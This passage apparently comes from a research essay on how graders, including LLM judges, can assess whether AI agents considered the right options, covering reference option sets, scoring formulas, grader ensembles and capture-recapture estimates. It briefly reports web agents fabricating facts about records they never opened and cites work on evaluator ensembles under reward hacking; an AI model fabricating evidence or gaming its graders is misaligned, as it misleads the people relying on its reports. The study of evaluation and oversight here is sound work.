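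Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, replies that van Fraassen can't accept that scientists can rank theories reliably while denying that they have any reason to expect one of those theories to be true. Ranking theories well depends on background knowledge, and if that knowledge is largely right, earlier scientists must have had good theories to choose from. Lipton adds that a reliable ranker could compare a theory with its negation, one of which must be true.

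Neither part transfers easily to a grader. A grader can rank renewal against switching from two price lists with no information about extensions, so a reliable ranking is little evidence that the list of options is complete. It can also compare "switching is the best option" with "something else is better". These two statements cover every possibility, but choosing between them requires estimating the probability that an unidentified better option exists. People did badly at a similar task in the fault-tree experiments.

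Another reply is that a method of choosing isn't to blame for flaws in the options it was given. This is a reasonable defence of the method, and decision analysts also rate reasoning and alternatives as separate requirements. But it doesn't help a grader whose job is to rate the alternatives.

Iranzo (*Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, 2001) finds Lipton's reply unconvincing but also rejects the assumption that a belief is justified only by comparison with its rivals. For a decision, the equivalent would be to judge the chosen option on its own merits. That works when the grader knows the most any option could be worth, as with the $10 disk. Without that maximum, an option can be satisfactory and still be much worse than the best one available.

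*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) offers a version that suits grading better. It holds that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. This restriction resembles the decision analysts' rule that an option has to be worth the effort of finding it. It also gives the grader something to look for in the record. If the supply agent asked its purchasing team and the current supplier what other arrangements were possible, and reported their answers, the grader has some reason to believe that no easy option is missing. If the record contains only two options and a comparison, the grader has no such reason, however careful the comparison is.

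## What a reference option set adds

A reference option set is a list of worthwhile options for one decision. A developer prepares it before grading and gives it to the grader. If the list for the supply decision includes asking for a six-month extension, the grader only has to check the agent's record to see whether the agent considered that option, without having to generate the option itself.

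The list's recall then replaces the grader's. In the earlier example, a grader as good as the agent listed 18% of the options the agent missed. If it gets each later step right 90% of the time, it catches 13% of them. With a list that contains 80% of the missed options, the same grader catches 58%. Somebody still has to think of the options, but only once per decision, and with more time and help than a grader usually has.

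### Building the list

The developer starts by gathering more suggestions than the final list will need. For the supply contract, a purchasing manager and a lawyer could each read the papers the agent had and write down what the company could do. The developer can also look in the company's files for what it did when other contracts ran out. Keeney takes the decision maker's objectives one at a time and asks what would serve each. For example, the company might split the order between two suppliers to secure its supply, or agree to a short extension to stay flexible.

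The developer can also run several agents on the same problem and keep every option any of them mentions. In *OptionWorld*, when one system failed a problem in every run, another system often solved it.

People should probably write their own suggestions before they see a model's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post about automatic grading, warns that people who only correct a model's draft tend to rubber-stamp it. It proposes that people write the points a good answer should contain themselves, while software matches those points to the answers so that people don't have to keep reading similar answers.

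The gathered suggestions then need sorting. These are hypothetical ones for the supply decision, with values on the same scale as before.

| Suggestion | What the developer does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Renew for three years | Keeps it | 40 |
| Renew for 35 months | Merges it with the three-year renewal | |
| Switch to the rival supplier | Keeps it | 55 |
| Ask for a six-month extension | Keeps it | 70 |
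| Arrange a stopgap deal while collecting bids | Merges it with the extension | |
| Split the order between the two suppliers | Keeps it | 62 |
| Build the parts in-house | Removes it, because it is worth less than renewing and takes long to investigate | 30 |
| Buy the supplier | Removes it, because the agent has no authority to do so | |
| Use a discount that the rival announced a month later | Removes it, because the agent could not have known | |

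Four options remain. The list depends on the agent's permissions as well as on the decision, so for an agent that may only renew or switch, the developer has to remove the extension and the split order.

The later discount is easy to spot because it has a date, but hindsight is harder to spot when it affects which of the options that were available at the time people think of. If the rival supplier went bankrupt the following year, experts who know this will think of the extension sooner and value it more highly than they would have on the day of the decision. The developer should give them only documents from before the decision, and preferably choose experts who don't know what happened next.

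The developer also has to finalize the list before anyone involved sees the agent's answer. Otherwise someone who dislikes the decision to switch can search for whatever option makes it look worst, and someone who likes it can stop searching early.

Building a reference option set takes expert time. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals needed about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its reference answer. A list of options for a real business decision would probably take longer.

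### Scoring a record against the list

The grader goes through the list one entry at a time and decides whether the record shows the agent considering it. The developer then has to turn these verdicts into a score. An obvious choice is coverage, the weighted share of the list that the agent considered:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{a \in L \cap S} w(a)}{\sum_{a \in L} w(a)}$$

Here $L$ is the reference set, $S$ is the considered set and $w(a)$ is the weight of option $a$. Suppose the developer weights each option by how much better it is than renewing, the company's default. The extension then gets a weight of 30, the split order 22, switching 15 and renewing 0.

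Another choice is to measure how much the agent's best option falls short of the best one known:

$$\ell = \max_{a \in L \cup S} v(a) - \max_{a \in S} v(a)$$

This is the part of missed-option regret that falls under the alternatives criterion, with the reference set used in place of all the options the agent had. Agent A below is the original supply agent, and the other two are hypothetical agents for comparison.

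| Agent | Options considered | Coverage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renew, switch | 22% | 15 |
| B | Renew, extend | 45% | 0 |
| C | Renew, switch, split the order | 55% | 8 |

Coverage ranks C first, although B considered the best option and C did not. It also gives agents a reason to mention options they don't need. The shortfall ranks the agents correctly if the values are right. Coverage becomes more useful when the values are uncertain. For example, if the supplier might refuse an extension, an agent that has also considered the split order is better prepared.

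A developer must also decide how much credit to give a near match. MIRAGE, a benchmark of 750 tasks for web agents, has agents handle suspicious refunds, moderate forum posts and review Wikipedia edits. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives full credit for the best action, 0.8 for an alternative with much the same practical effect, and none for anything else. For instance, flagging and monitoring a suspected fraud gets 0.8 when the best action is to deny the refund. This scoring agreed with human judgment 94% of the time. When an option list includes values, the grader can score near matches more precisely. If an agent considers a three-month extension, the grader can estimate its value instead of applying a fixed discount.

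Suppose agent D considers renewing, switching and signing a joint contract with another buyer. D chooses the joint contract, which is worth 80 but isn't on the list. A grader that looks only at the list gives D the same score as A, a shortfall of 15, although D made the best decision of the four.

The grader therefore has to judge options outside the list separately. It applies the same checks the developer applied to the listed options, such as whether the other buyer had agreed in writing and whether the price is realistic. If the joint contract passes, it belongs in $S$ with a value of 80, and D's shortfall is zero.

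The other agents should now lose marks only if they could have found the joint contract with reasonable effort. If the other buyer's offer was in an inbox that all four agents could read, the developer should add the joint contract to the list and regrade everyone. The shortfalls of A, B and C then each rise by 10, to 25, 10 and 18, and their order stays the same. If only D had access to that inbox, D keeps its credit and the others' scores don't change.

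### How much references help graders

The closest evidence comes from studies that gave graders reference answers to questions. None of the studies below gave graders a list of options for a decision.

In *No Free Labels*, financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test, after correcting 15 of its model-written reference answers. Six models answered all the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task, the grader saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one.

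The researchers separated the questions that a grader had itself answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

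The expert's answer helped most when the grader lacked the relevant knowledge, and the grader's own answer made its verdicts worse in those cases. A grader of alternatives also needs help where it lacks knowledge. Writing its own list of options before reading the record may help it check more systematically, but won't give it options it would not have thought of. With expert answers, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could give better verdicts than GPT-4o without them.

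A wrong reference can be worse than none. The researchers altered some expert answers to look similar but reach the wrong result. With these references, the five graders' average agreement was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. Answers taken from unrelated questions did little harm. By analogy, an extension that the company could never have obtained may damage an option list more than an obviously out-of-place entry.

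Using GPT-4o's answers as references gave an agreement of 0.61 when people had first checked that the answers were correct, compared with 0.69 for expert answers. So a model could draft references for a person to verify. This works less well for options, because confirming every entry on a list doesn't show that the list is complete.

How the grader uses the reference also matters. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as graders on five sets of answer pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. With a standard prompt and no reference, the graders agreed with people 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference to that prompt raised agreement only to 74.0%, but a new prompt that explained how to use the reference raised it to 79.1%. The researchers' own prompt without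 a reference scored 73.7%, so part of that gain came from better instructions in general.

Weak graders gained the most. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% with the standard prompt to 77.5% with the new prompt and reference, while Llama 3.1 70B, the best grader without a reference, rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Current models are much stronger than either, so a list written by a somewhat better model may add little for them. But Shi and colleagues found that stronger graders gained when people had edited the references.

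One line of the successful prompt tells the grader to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This is reasonable when the reference is a complete answer and extra material is padding, but under the alternatives criterion it would lead the grader to penalize agent D for the joint contract.

Without a reference, graders tend to be generous and inconsistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by having each rate the same answers ten times. Even the steadiest graders gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, and some models gave the worse answer in a pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong in isolation, and the disk agent's three sensible options would too.

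References also make graders agree more often. In Shi and colleagues' tests, average agreement between pairs of graders rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how agents handle private information, found a similar improvement when graders saw people's annotations of reference responses. For alternatives, though, agreement is a poor sign of accuracy, because if the list lacks the extension, graders who follow it closely will all conclude that the supply agent missed nothing.

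### Graders that don't believe the list

A grader may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions from four datasets with wrong ones. They instructed 13 graders to mark answers by the reference provided, regardless of its content. A grader that followed this instruction perfectly would do equally well with true and false references.

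On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with a randomly chosen one. Its usual mistake was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. Wrong but plausible replacements lowered its accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. With random replacements on science questions, a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

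Lee and colleagues traced the failures to the graders' own beliefs. The loss nearly disappeared when the false reference matched the grader's own belief. Losses were also small for facts that change quickly, perhaps because the graders held weaker beliefs about them. Prompting helped only partly. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on the random science replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

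A grader probably has no strong assumptions about one company's parts contract. The risk is greater when an entry contradicts one of its general assumptions, such as that suppliers never grant short extensions. The grader might then credit A for not wasting time on the extension, or mark B down for choosing it.

Following the reference list strictly isn't ideal either, because real lists contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues saw some graders correctly overrule a wrong reference. A developer can avoid much of the conflict by asking separately whether the record mentions an option and whether that option has value. The grader can check the record for a short extension even if it doubts that the supplier would agree to one. It can then report that doubt, and a person can check the contract.

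### Matching different words to the same option

Models are very good at matching short answers to a reference. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found 98% to 100% agreement between a model grader and a human on short factual questions, with synonyms counted as correct. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory on long tasks, the grader agreed with human verdicts on 92.67% of 300 answers.

If the grader's mistakes are independent, it gets at least one of ten entries wrong 18% of the time at 98% accuracy and 53% of the time at 92.67%. When the shortfall is the score, many of these errors won't matter, because they concern options that aren't the best. But options are often harder to match than facts. An agent might write that the company should "keep buying month to month until the bids are in", which serves the same purpose as the extension but may involve different terms. If the grader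 wrongly rejects a match, it reports that the agent missed an option it had considered, and if it matches too loosely, it can overlook an option the agent did miss.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares agents' plans with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The human plans came from steps that experts had marked as essential, which GPT-5 nano turned into readable plans and the researchers corrected by hand. GPT-5 nano also wrote its own plans and matched the agents' plans to the human ones.

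The model's plain-language plans matched 60.6% of the human steps exactly, split another 29.5% into smaller steps, and omitted only 4.2% entirely. Of the model's own steps, 29.4% matched nothing in the human plan, and the paper describes such steps as redundant or spurious. One of them was to run a different search if the first failed to find a suitable guide to a video game. That is a sensible fallback, but it didn't match because the human plan covered only the case where nothing goes wrong.

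After the agents revised their plans in response to problems on the websites, exact matches fell to 56.1% and unmatched steps rose to 35.0%, even though revising substantially improved task success overall. An agent can apparently get better at a task while its plan matches the reference less closely. Plan steps are not rival options, but a grader could similarly undervalue good options if it treats everything outside the reference list as filler.

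Sakib and colleagues gave their grader the important facts and the correct verdict for each task instead of a plan. Each task hides decisive evidence, such as an order history that clears a customer suspected of fraud. The grader scores the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores on 100 cases. The researchers placed all the evidence where an agent could reach it, so the reference contains only facts the agent could have found.

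The researchers ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and subject, agents scored higher on decisions than on reasoning. On the forum tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% on decisions and 28.0% on reasoning. A grader that checked only the final action would have missed this difference. They also found fabricated facts in 12.6% of the runs, including references to records the agent had never opened. An agent's claim that the supplier refused an extension therefore needs checking too.

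### What search-engine tests show about incomplete lists

Researchers who test search engines have long dealt with incomplete reference lists. They want to know which documents in a collection are relevant to a query, but nobody can read a million documents for every query. Since 1992, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of evaluation workshops, has used pooling. Organisers collect the top documents from many search systems, people judge that pool, and any document outside it counts as irrelevant.

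A system that finds relevant documents no other system found can then score too low, because documents outside the judged pool count as irrelevant. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a case from a collection of just over a million news articles. Fifty sets of search results each contributed their top 55 documents for each of 50 topics to the pool of documents to be judged. One set, from a company called Sabir Research, contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other set contributed. It scored 0.266 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If it had not contributed to the pool, those documents would have counted as irrelevant and the same results would have scored 0.202.

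The Sabir system built its queries from words in documents that people had judged relevant in an older collection. Most other systems favoured articles containing the words in the topic's title, and in a large collection such articles can fill the pool. Option lists could have a similar bias. The supply task mentions a contract and a supplier, so people and agents will readily suggest renewing or extending the contract, or switching suppliers. They may never suggest redesigning the product so that it no longer needs the part.

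A developer can test for this problem by removing the options that only one source contributed and then regrading agents from that source. If their scores drop a lot, the list would have been unfair to them without that source's contributions. But Buckley and colleagues warn that the test finds nothing if all the contributors are alike. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) adds that such tests depend on the systems available when the collection was built, so they can miss "unknown unknowns".

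The gap is worse for new kinds of system. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz and Mitra, 2020) simulated pools drawn only from traditional search systems and found that these could give biased results for systems based on deep learning. Grading against a list written by one family of language models has a similar weakness, and may score agents from that family too high and others too low.

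The remedy in search research is to judge new documents when they appear instead of assuming they are irrelevant. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tested this on four benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 to judge results from 11 search systems. They first counted documents that only one family of systems had retrieved as irrelevant, which reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems. Judging those documents corrected all 19 errors. This result was nearly guaranteed, because judging restored the documents they had removed. The method also can't account for relevant documents that none of the 11 systems retrieved. It was cheaper than judging each system separately, because the systems' results overlapped and 66% of the judgments were redundant.

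The equivalent for the supply decision is to judge D's joint contract when it appears, store the valuation, and reuse it for the next agent that proposes the same contract.

### Scoring lists of diagnoses

Examiners in medicine can use a similar method to grade differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that doctors think could explain a patient's symptoms. They can check whether a list includes the diagnosis that later tests confirmed, perhaps giving partial credit for a closely related condition, or compare the list with one that experts wrote from the same patient notes.

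The confirmed diagnosis is less open to dispute, but scoring against it introduces hindsight. A doctor may lose marks for leaving out a rare disease that nothing in the early notes suggested. An expert list avoids this if the experts see only what the doctor saw. It can also flag conditions that a doctor must not overlook. A heart attack belongs on the list for chest pain even when indigestion is more likely, because missing it could be fatal. A developer can likewise weight an option by what the company would lose if the agent overlooked it, rather than by how many experts named it.

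Decisions have no equivalent of the confirmed diagnosis. If the company switches suppliers, it learns how the switch went but never how the extension would have gone. Only the expert-list method can be used for decisions, and it still depends on what the experts thought of.

### Criteria from rival attempts

Several attempts at the same decision can supply grading criteria as well as options. A developer can give a model two agents' records, ask what one did that the other didn't, and turn each difference that matters into a rubric item. For example, comparing A with B would show that only B asked the current supplier about a short extension, so the developer might add an item on whether the agent considered delaying the long-term commitment.

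This is easier than asking a model to write the criteria from scratch, because the good option is already written down. The broader wording also covers options that neither agent mentioned, such as buying a few months' stock while the company collects bids. But the model will also list differences that don't matter, such as B's longer memo. The developer should keep only those that could lead to a better decision, which again requires judging the options' value.

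If the developer writes new criteria after comparing A with a stronger rival, the rubric will include whatever A did worse and may leave out what it did better. The developer can avoid this by taking the criteria from a separate group of attempts, or by applying every new criterion to all the agents that faced the decision. Neither precaution helps if the rivals overlooked the same options as A. If they had all chosen only between renewing and switching, comparing them would not have revealed the extension.

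## What several graders add

A developer can give the same record to several graders, either different models or one model run several times, and combine their answers by voting or pooling. Voting keeps what most graders agree on, such as a verdict that the supply agent should pass. Pooling keeps every option that any grader names.

### Voting on a verdict and pooling options

Suppose three graders each independently have a 20% chance of identifying the six-month extension that the supply agent missed. The probability that at least one identifies it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, but the probability that two or more do is only about 10%. If each grader fails the agent only when it identifies the extension, a majority vote is about half as likely to catch the omission as a single grader.

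Adding voters makes this worse. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right as the group grows if each voter is right more often than wrong, and less likely if each is usually wrong. The last column of this table assumes that each grader also has a 10% chance of raising a spurious option, such as an exit clause that the contract doesn't contain.

| Graders | Majority names the missed option | At least one names it | At least one raises a spurious option |
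|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% | 41% |
| 9 | 2% | 87% | 61% |

Averaging the graders' scores also hides the agent's missed option. If one grader finds the extension and calculates a regret of 15 while the other two calculate 0, the average is 5 and the median is 0. If every option were real and every valuation exact, the developer should use the highest estimate, but in practice that estimate is also the most likely to include an invented option or an inflated value.

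Pooled options therefore need a second judgment. Voting works much better at that step, because graders are usually better at judging a named option than at thinking of one. If three graders again work independently and each judges a named option correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. A developer who pools the options and then has the graders vote on each one catches about 44% of the misses and penalizes the agent for a spurious option about 3% of the time.

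Those figures depend heavily on the graders being independent. Suppose instead that each grader's 20% is an average of 38% on half of the decisions and 2% on the other half. Three graders together then find the missed option 41% of the time instead of 49%, and nine find it 58% instead of 87%.

### How independent the graders are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine models from seven families add to one another as judges. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli compared the models' verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

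The measure is the effective number of votes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A majority of nine independent judges of the same quality would be expected to be right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Panels can still be useful, because a developer would need labelled examples to know which member is best. But unanimity is less reassuring given these results, since all nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them.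 Some of these items may be ambiguous, as people disagreed about many of them.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Models from the same family had an average error correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

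Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. The models are now old, and the paper found a correlation but did not establish its cause.

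More recent models show the same pattern when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares five judges using 5,003 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded. Two of the judges were classifiers that return probabilities without writing any reasoning, and the other three were ordinary language models. Despite this difference, the language models usually repeated the classifiers' most confident errors. For one classifier, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated these errors, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

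On the criteria with several ordered levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. A shared habit, such as marking more strictly than people do, could explain some of this agreement. The agreement would still mislead a developer who took it as a sign that the score was right.

In these experiments, models chose among given answers, so the results apply most directly to the vote over pooled options. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested votes, medians and several learned ways of combining code reviewers that picked the better of two changes. The combination selected on separate data only tied the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5%. If the supply agent's graders all predict that suppliers will refuse short extensions, a vote will reject the extension no matter how many graders there are.

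### What the whole panel misses

The average correlation between pairs of graders doesn't show how often all of them fail together. For example, three graders, A, B and C, might judge four equally common kinds of decision. In one panel, A and B miss the best option in the first kind, A and C miss it in the second, B and C miss it in the third, and nobody misses it in the fourth. In another panel, all three miss it in the first kind, and each misses it alone in one of the other three. In both panels, each grader misses the best option half the time and the correlation between every pair is zero, but all three miss it together only in the second panel, in a quarter of decisions.

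In both panels, each grader misses the option half the time, and both graders in any pair miss it a quarter of the time. Pooling the whole first panel always finds the option, but pooling the second finds it only three quarters of the time, a difference that a developer who measured only pairs could not detect.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point and measures the size of the effect. If $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, then no vote or other rule that returns one of the models' own answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. On a set of 330 maths problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

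Pooling alternatives from several graders has the same limit. If all the graders miss the joint contract with another buyer in the same 30% of decisions where it was available, the pool contains it in at most 70%. To measure how often they all miss an option, a developer needs decisions where someone other than the graders has already identified it.

Graders can also share an error in how they value an option. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Applied to options, grader $j$'s estimate is

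$$\hat v_j = v + c + u_j$$

where $v$ is the true value, $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is that grader's own error. With $J$ graders whose own errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the average estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding graders shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The graders' disagreement depends only on the $u_j$, so it doesn't reveal the shared error either.

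No analysis of the estimates can reveal an error that all the graders share. Suppose five graders all value the extension at about 70. They may be right, or the extension may be worth only 50 because this supplier almost always refuses, in which case the agent was right to switch for 55. The five estimates are the same either way, so settling the question requires evidence from outside the panel, such as the supplier's past replies.

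Averaging still removes the errors that graders don't share. Afrin and Shihab had judge models pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and overstated the quality of their choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five led to clearly better choices than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very weak (only 3% were correct), so the gain may not be the same size with stronger models.

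### Pooled criticisms of research papers

The closest test of pooling comes from peer review. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, asked models to list possible criticisms of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, then checked how many of the human reviewers' criticisms appeared in the lists. Finding a criticism resembles finding a missed option because the model has no list to choose from.

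On 93 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote 32 criticisms per paper. Sol's lists covered 39% of the human criticisms on average, DeepSeek's covered 42%, and the two together covered 54%. Independent lists with the same recall would have covered about 65% together, so the models overlapped more than chance would predict, but each still found hundreds of criticisms that the other missed. The combined list was twice as long as either model's own, so some of the gain would probably have come from asking one model for 64 criticisms per paper.

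Asking one model for more criticisms was inefficient, however. On ten papers with 178 human criticisms, DeepSeek wrote 512 criticisms per paper in independent batches and covered 44.9% of the human ones. Only 12.8% of what it wrote was distinct. Parsa and Rezaei then rejected any criticism close to one they had already accepted, gave the model a list of ideas to avoid, and kept asking until they had 512 distinct criticisms per paper. Coverage rose to 78.7%, but this took 5.2 times as many tokens.

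For the supply decision, a developer could collect the graders' first suggestions, merge the duplicates and ask for options that differ from all of them. Ruling out renewal, switching and an extension might lead a grader to suggest a joint contract or buying extra stock. Asking for more suggestions brings diminishing returns, though. In the peer-review test, the last quarter of each paper's 512 criticisms matched only nine more human criticisms across all ten papers. Stopping after two rounds with few new ideas cut token use by 92%, but average recall per paper fell from 80% to 61%.

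The larger problem was choosing from the pool. Parsa and Rezaei started with 256 criticisms per paper, which covered 79% of the human criticisms when weighted by seriousness. Someone who knew the human reviews could have kept all of that coverage with 32 of the 256. Models that saw only the paper picked 32 that covered 40% to 44%. One model's ratings of the criticisms had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with how useful the criticisms were for matching the human reviews.

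That loss probably overstates how badly the models chose. A paper's few reviewers don't find every fault, so a model that left out one of their criticisms may have chosen a sound one they missed. In one example that no reviewer had raised, the model pointed out that a paper had extracted answers differently for two groups of models, which could have distorted the comparison. Parsa and Rezaei's expert assessment of such criticisms is not finished.

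The number of matches also depended on which model counted them. Sol and DeepSeek each compared 45,568 pairs of model and human criticisms, using the same cut-off. Sol judged 660 pairs to be the same criticism, and DeepSeek judged only eight to be. DeepSeek's probabilities were evidently on a different scale, and a developer could adjust the cut-off to account for this. Without that adjustment, a matcher like DeepSeek would treat almost every pooled option as new, even when the agent had considered it in different words.

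A grader has to pick out a good missed option from the weaker suggestions in the pool, but it doesn't have to keep exactly 32 options.

### When another reviewer adds something new

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a Claude model write 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. A fresh review by the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Thirty-five errors appeared in both reviews, so together they found 85. Two reviews by the Claude model together found only 64.

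GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. On the same material, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A third model from another company added two errors to the 85. Song's results also varied a lot between runs, and nobody checked by hand whether the software had matched findings to errors correctly.

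In other review tasks, pooling has had mixed results. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), pooling two models' comments on code lowered the overall score, because the second model found mostly the same bugs and added its own false alarms. On 19 of 150 code samples, none of five models found anything. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), however, combining up to six reviews from the same AI reviewer steadily improved its detection of contradictions in papers, with the second review usually bringing the largest gain. Repeated reviews can help when a single pass misses something the model is able to find.

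A human grader may add more than another model would. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and experts listed for cancer research. The models mostly named the same limitations, while the experts' lists differed from and complemented one another. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers, though this difference doesn't show that either group was right.

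Stronger evidence comes from a literature search whose results people had verified. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts to pick out 316 relevant records. Seven records turned up in only one attempt each, and people made that attempt every time. For the supply decision, a developer who already has suggestions from three models might therefore gain more from asking a purchasing manager than from adding a fourth model.

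### Estimating what nobody listed

The overlap between two lists can suggest how many options neither contains. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. A high share of marked animals suggests that the first catch included much of the population.

Suppose one grader lists six worthwhile options for the supply decision and another lists five, with three in common. The first grader found three of the second's five, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all the options. If its six options are 60% of the total, there are ten. The two lists contain eight different options between them, so about two remain unseen. In general, lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ options with $m$ in common give the estimate

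$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With such short lists, one match changes the estimate a lot. If the graders share four options, the estimate drops to 7.5, and they have listed seven between them, so almost nothing seems to be missing. If they share only two, the estimate rises to 15. A matcher that counts a stopgap deal and a short extension as different options would therefore make the lists look much less complete than they are.

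The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every option is equally easy to find. Graders that find the same options easy will have a large overlap, and the formula will treat that overlap as evidence of good coverage. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the chance that a grader finds an option. For two equally able graders and many options, the estimate comes to about

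$$\frac{\hat N}{N} \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the true number $N$. With the chances from the earlier example, in which an agent's equal found only 18% of its misses, this is 61%. Given 1,000 options, the two graders would list 590 between them and the formula would predict about 20 more, when 410 were actually missing.

Song's experiment shows a similar error with real reviews. The reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which implies a total of 102 errors, 17 of them missed. They actually missed 65. The averages in Parsa and Rezaei's test imply a total that is only about 60% of the number of human criticisms. In both cases, the estimate would have left out most of what the models missed.

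Software engineers have applied this method to inspections since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several people read a document separately and list its defects. The overlap between their lists helps a manager decide whether to order another inspection. The first users had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

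Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested capture-recapture with professional inspectors at NASA and requirements documents whose defects were known. The method tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors, and no version of it was accurate enough with so few. For four or more inspectors, the researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

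Two inspectors can still provide enough information for a rough decision. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, ran simulations in which a manager used the estimate to decide whether a document needed a second inspection. The best version was one designed for small samples, and it led to better decisions than never inspecting again. For six and five options with three in common, that version gives

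$$\frac{(6+1)(5+1)}{3+1} - 1 = 9.5$$

It also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, where the simpler formula would divide by zero.

A developer can likewise treat low overlap as a reason to keep looking. If few real options appear on both graders' lists, others are probably missing. If most appear on both, the lists may be nearly complete, or both graders may be missing the same options, and overlap alone can't show which. Overlap also doesn't show how valuable the missing options are, so an estimate that two are missing doesn't justify lowering the supply agent's score.

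### Critics and debate

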